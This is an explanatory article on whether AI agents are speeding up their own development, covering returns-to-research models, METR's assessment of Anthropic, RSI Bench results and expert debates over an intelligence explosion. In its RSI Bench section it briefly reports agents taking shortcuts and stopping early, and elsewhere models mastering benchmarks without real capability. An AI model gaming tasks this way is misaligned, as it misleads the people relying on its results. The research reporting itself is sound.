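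## 2026: are AI agents speeding up their own development?

A model trained with RL can write training code, prepare data and run experiments for its successor, and AI companies now rely on this help. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If such help makes each model arrive sooner than the last, progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped buying chips. Whether this happens depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly research gets harder.

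### A simple model of the loop

Let E be all the research effort so far, and let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of each chip. Suppose that:

S = E^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when total effort doubles. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done makes software twice as good. If r is 0.5, the same improvement takes four times the research.

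Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much new work as the one before, but the automated researchers have become 2^r times as productive in the meantime. So:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take this long:

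| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 22.4 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |

Below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, and at 1.5 the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the acceleration first.

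### How well researchers know r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the compute needed for a given task has recently fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates from several fields:

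| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's own | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so it's unclear from the data whether the loop would speed up or fade. Most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's figure comes from efficiency growth, which could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided nothing else held it back. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had called the evidence inconclusive but such growth plausible enough to prepare for.

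Tadepalli drops the simple model's assumption that many weak researchers are equal to one strong one, and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and get no more done in total. Progress accelerates without limit only if the returns on both exceed 1.

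To measure capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. By this measure, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, while the return on efficiency is 1.07, as noted above. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

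### What a fixed supply of chips changes

Both models count the chips needed to run automated researchers but not the chips needed for their experiments. A company with enough chips for 20 large experiments a month will get 20 results however many automated researchers it runs, although better researchers would choose better experiments.

Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. With the number of chips fixed, software that is four times as good only doubles the rate of research. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, and all the central estimates are below that. The threshold is lower if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

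Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Extra labour was a good substitute for compute in their first model, but in their second, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest training runs, it was of almost no use without more compute.

The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at full scale. In RL, small experiments are sometimes misleading. In the ScaleRL experiments, the recipe with longer answers looked much worse after 10,000 GPU-hours but had the higher performance ceiling. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small pretraining runs, and that automated research might find better ways to extrapolate.

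### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These models predict what might happen after AI takes over research, whereas METR investigated whether AI had already begun to speed it up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

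The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate of the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be an underestimate.

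METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help, and AI would be raising that pace by about 60%. By the same arithmetic, the 1.4 figure implies that AI adds about 30%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

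One of those factors may have been RL itself, which Anthropic seems to have scaled up later than OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR separate metrics on pretraining and RL, including the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. This data might separate the effect of RL from that of AI assistance.

Outsiders can't check how METR weighed those data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it isn't necessarily clear proof. The remaining public evidence is mostly a change of slope on one company's index, which measures well-specified tasks.

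Even that change is easier to see with recent internal models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from public models alone. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private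 version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Doubling progress takes more than double the research

If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra's calculation starts with two sources of progress, training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributed half of the old pace. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of three, or nine times.

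Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. The current figure may be nearer ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But if AI has raised the pace of progress by only 30%, then under the same assumptions, researchers need to be only 2.6 times as fast. Small differences in the measured acceleration therefore make a large difference to how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers.

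Redwood Research defines AI speed-ups strictly. By its definition, AI makes a company four times as productive only if the company would be equally happy with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An employee who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time may honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this definition. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain that met the definition very unlikely.

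Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Every mathematical model Kwa tried gave a speed-up of more than two from coding agents alone. In a simple case where code and other work contribute equally to research, eight times the code with everything else unchanged yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the estimated speed-up would be lower if the new code were longer or less useful.

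### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The evidence from Google is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google DeepMind published with a new model in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people stayed involved. According to Chan and colleagues, Google had reported earlier in the year that it used AI, to varying degrees, in almost all of its coding, technical design and search for research ideas.

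On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that AI had helped design the models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself.

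Both accounts could be accurate. AI can do a lot of useful work on a model without speeding up its development overall, if people, experiments or training runs still limit the pace. The four models also offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their close release dates don't represent four successive advances. Kavukcuoglu was also describing a slightly later period, but he gave no measurement of it. For now, the October report is the better evidence on Google, and it suggests that heavy use of AI does not automatically produce the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

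### RSI Bench

Companies' internal data mix the work of agents with that of their staff. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, tested agents working alone. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, contributed by about 60 researchers. An agent receives code, data and a working method, and has up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve the method. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between the starting method and a perfect result the agent has closed. If the starting method solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of 89 points, or 71% of the gap.

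OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7%, the best of 13 models, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training. They often failed by stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or taking shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

The low pretraining score may look worse than it is. On some tasks a perfect score requires zero loss, which no model of real text can reach because nobody can predict every word. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 in November 2026. That drop would close 16% of the gap under this scoring, and it took one of the largest AI companies more than three and a half years. An agent that closed 6% in an afternoon would have done well, although a small, simple baseline is much easier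 to improve than a leading company's best method.

RSI Bench also tests something narrower than METR did. An agent that can't choose the right experiment may still save a researcher days by running it. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that current agents can't replace researchers, but weak evidence about how much agents speed up researchers' work.

### Arguments over bottlenecks

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the self-improvement loop to weaken as it runs. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that runaway progress rests on three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement makes the next one bigger, and that no friction builds up. Lambert thinks adding agents and compute to a problem produces more and more repetition and waste.

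Lambert's main example is that agents can automate only narrow research. An agent can work all night to lower one test score, but a leading model has to improve on many measures without getting worse at others. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one number.

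Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. That prediction is hard to test without choosing a scale, because progress that is linear on the capabilities index can be exponential on METR's chart. Lambert wrote in March, and METR's later finding is evidence against the idea that friction was already cancelling out the gains. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

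Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made a more quantitative case in September in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is just to sustain itself. A weaker loop still helps. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain one-fifth as large. An initial improvement of 10 points then brings another 2, then 0.4, and so on. The total approaches 12.5, a quarter more than people and chips would have achieved without the feedback.

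Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. This fits Ord's estimates and the measured curves for RL. His argument that there was no sign of acceleration now looks weaker, because METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic six weeks later. The pooled figure of 1.4 is less clearly at odds with his view, and a one-time doubling of the pace would not show that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. Naam says that better data could change his mind.

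Three researchers who build models made related points in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to uneven ability. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but the areas where it has poor judgment or can't check its own work then hold up research. A model that writes far more code than a person can doesn't make that person 100 times as productive.

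Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, described how models might master everything that people put into a benchmark or an RL environment and still disappoint outside it. Millidge considered this unlikely because RL already produces some skills that carry over to new settings. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far today's training recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the recipe is near its limit, even a huge population of automated researchers would have little left to find until they invented a different one.

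Those who expect faster progress reply that these weaknesses are shrinking. Cotra argues that more capable models will speed up researchers further, that these gains will compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes this feedback loop is already self-sustaining, which Naam disputes. Chan and colleagues think AI has not yet reached that point but is probably approaching it.

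The two sides still disagreed after METR's report. In late November, Patel (2026) asked two forecasters about the question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

### Coding help and the part that runs through RL

Most of the evidence concerns agents' general help with AI research, especially coding. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made a piece of this code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. RL probably contributed to this skill, since speedups are easy to verify, but faster training code makes both pretraining and RL more efficient.

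Such help can also make RL cheaper. Generating attempts took 43.8% of Xiaomi's RL bill for MiMo-V2.6 Pro. If agents doubled the speed of that step, the bill would fall by 22%, and the same money would buy about 1.28 times as much RL. On OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3, that much extra RL corresponds to a gain of less than two points on the AIME. The next two points would require another speed-up of the same proportion, so agents would have to keep finding speed-ups.

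A more direct loop has RL-trained models build the environments, grade the attempts and write the examples that train their successors. Its practical advantage is that a company can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, whereas a pretraining run can last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out. AI research also suits RL, because an agent can make a change, run the code and measure whether the result improved. On RSI Bench, agents did better in post-training than in pretraining, which is consistent with post-training being the easier route to self-improvement. The loop is weakest at choosing goals, since models that set their own tasks have so far needed people to keep those tasks useful.

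Lambert accepts that RL is more directly tied to measurable gains than pretraining is, because most RL environments can also be used as tests. But a model that gets better at the tasks in those environments does not necessarily get better at designing experiments or building its successor.

Tadepalli's two conditions suggest a further limit. The return on capability already looks high enough, and RL has helped raise it by lengthening time horizons. Efficiency is the harder condition to meet, and RL has mixed effects on it. Long chains of thought use more compute per task, but learning to reach the same answer in fewer tokens frees chips for other research. Automated researchers also use chips that could otherwise run the rollouts that train the next model.

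No public estimate separates the effects of these routes. METR estimates that AI causes 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, but that figure covers everything from routine coding to the design of RL environments. Only Anthropic and METR have seen the data that might break it down.
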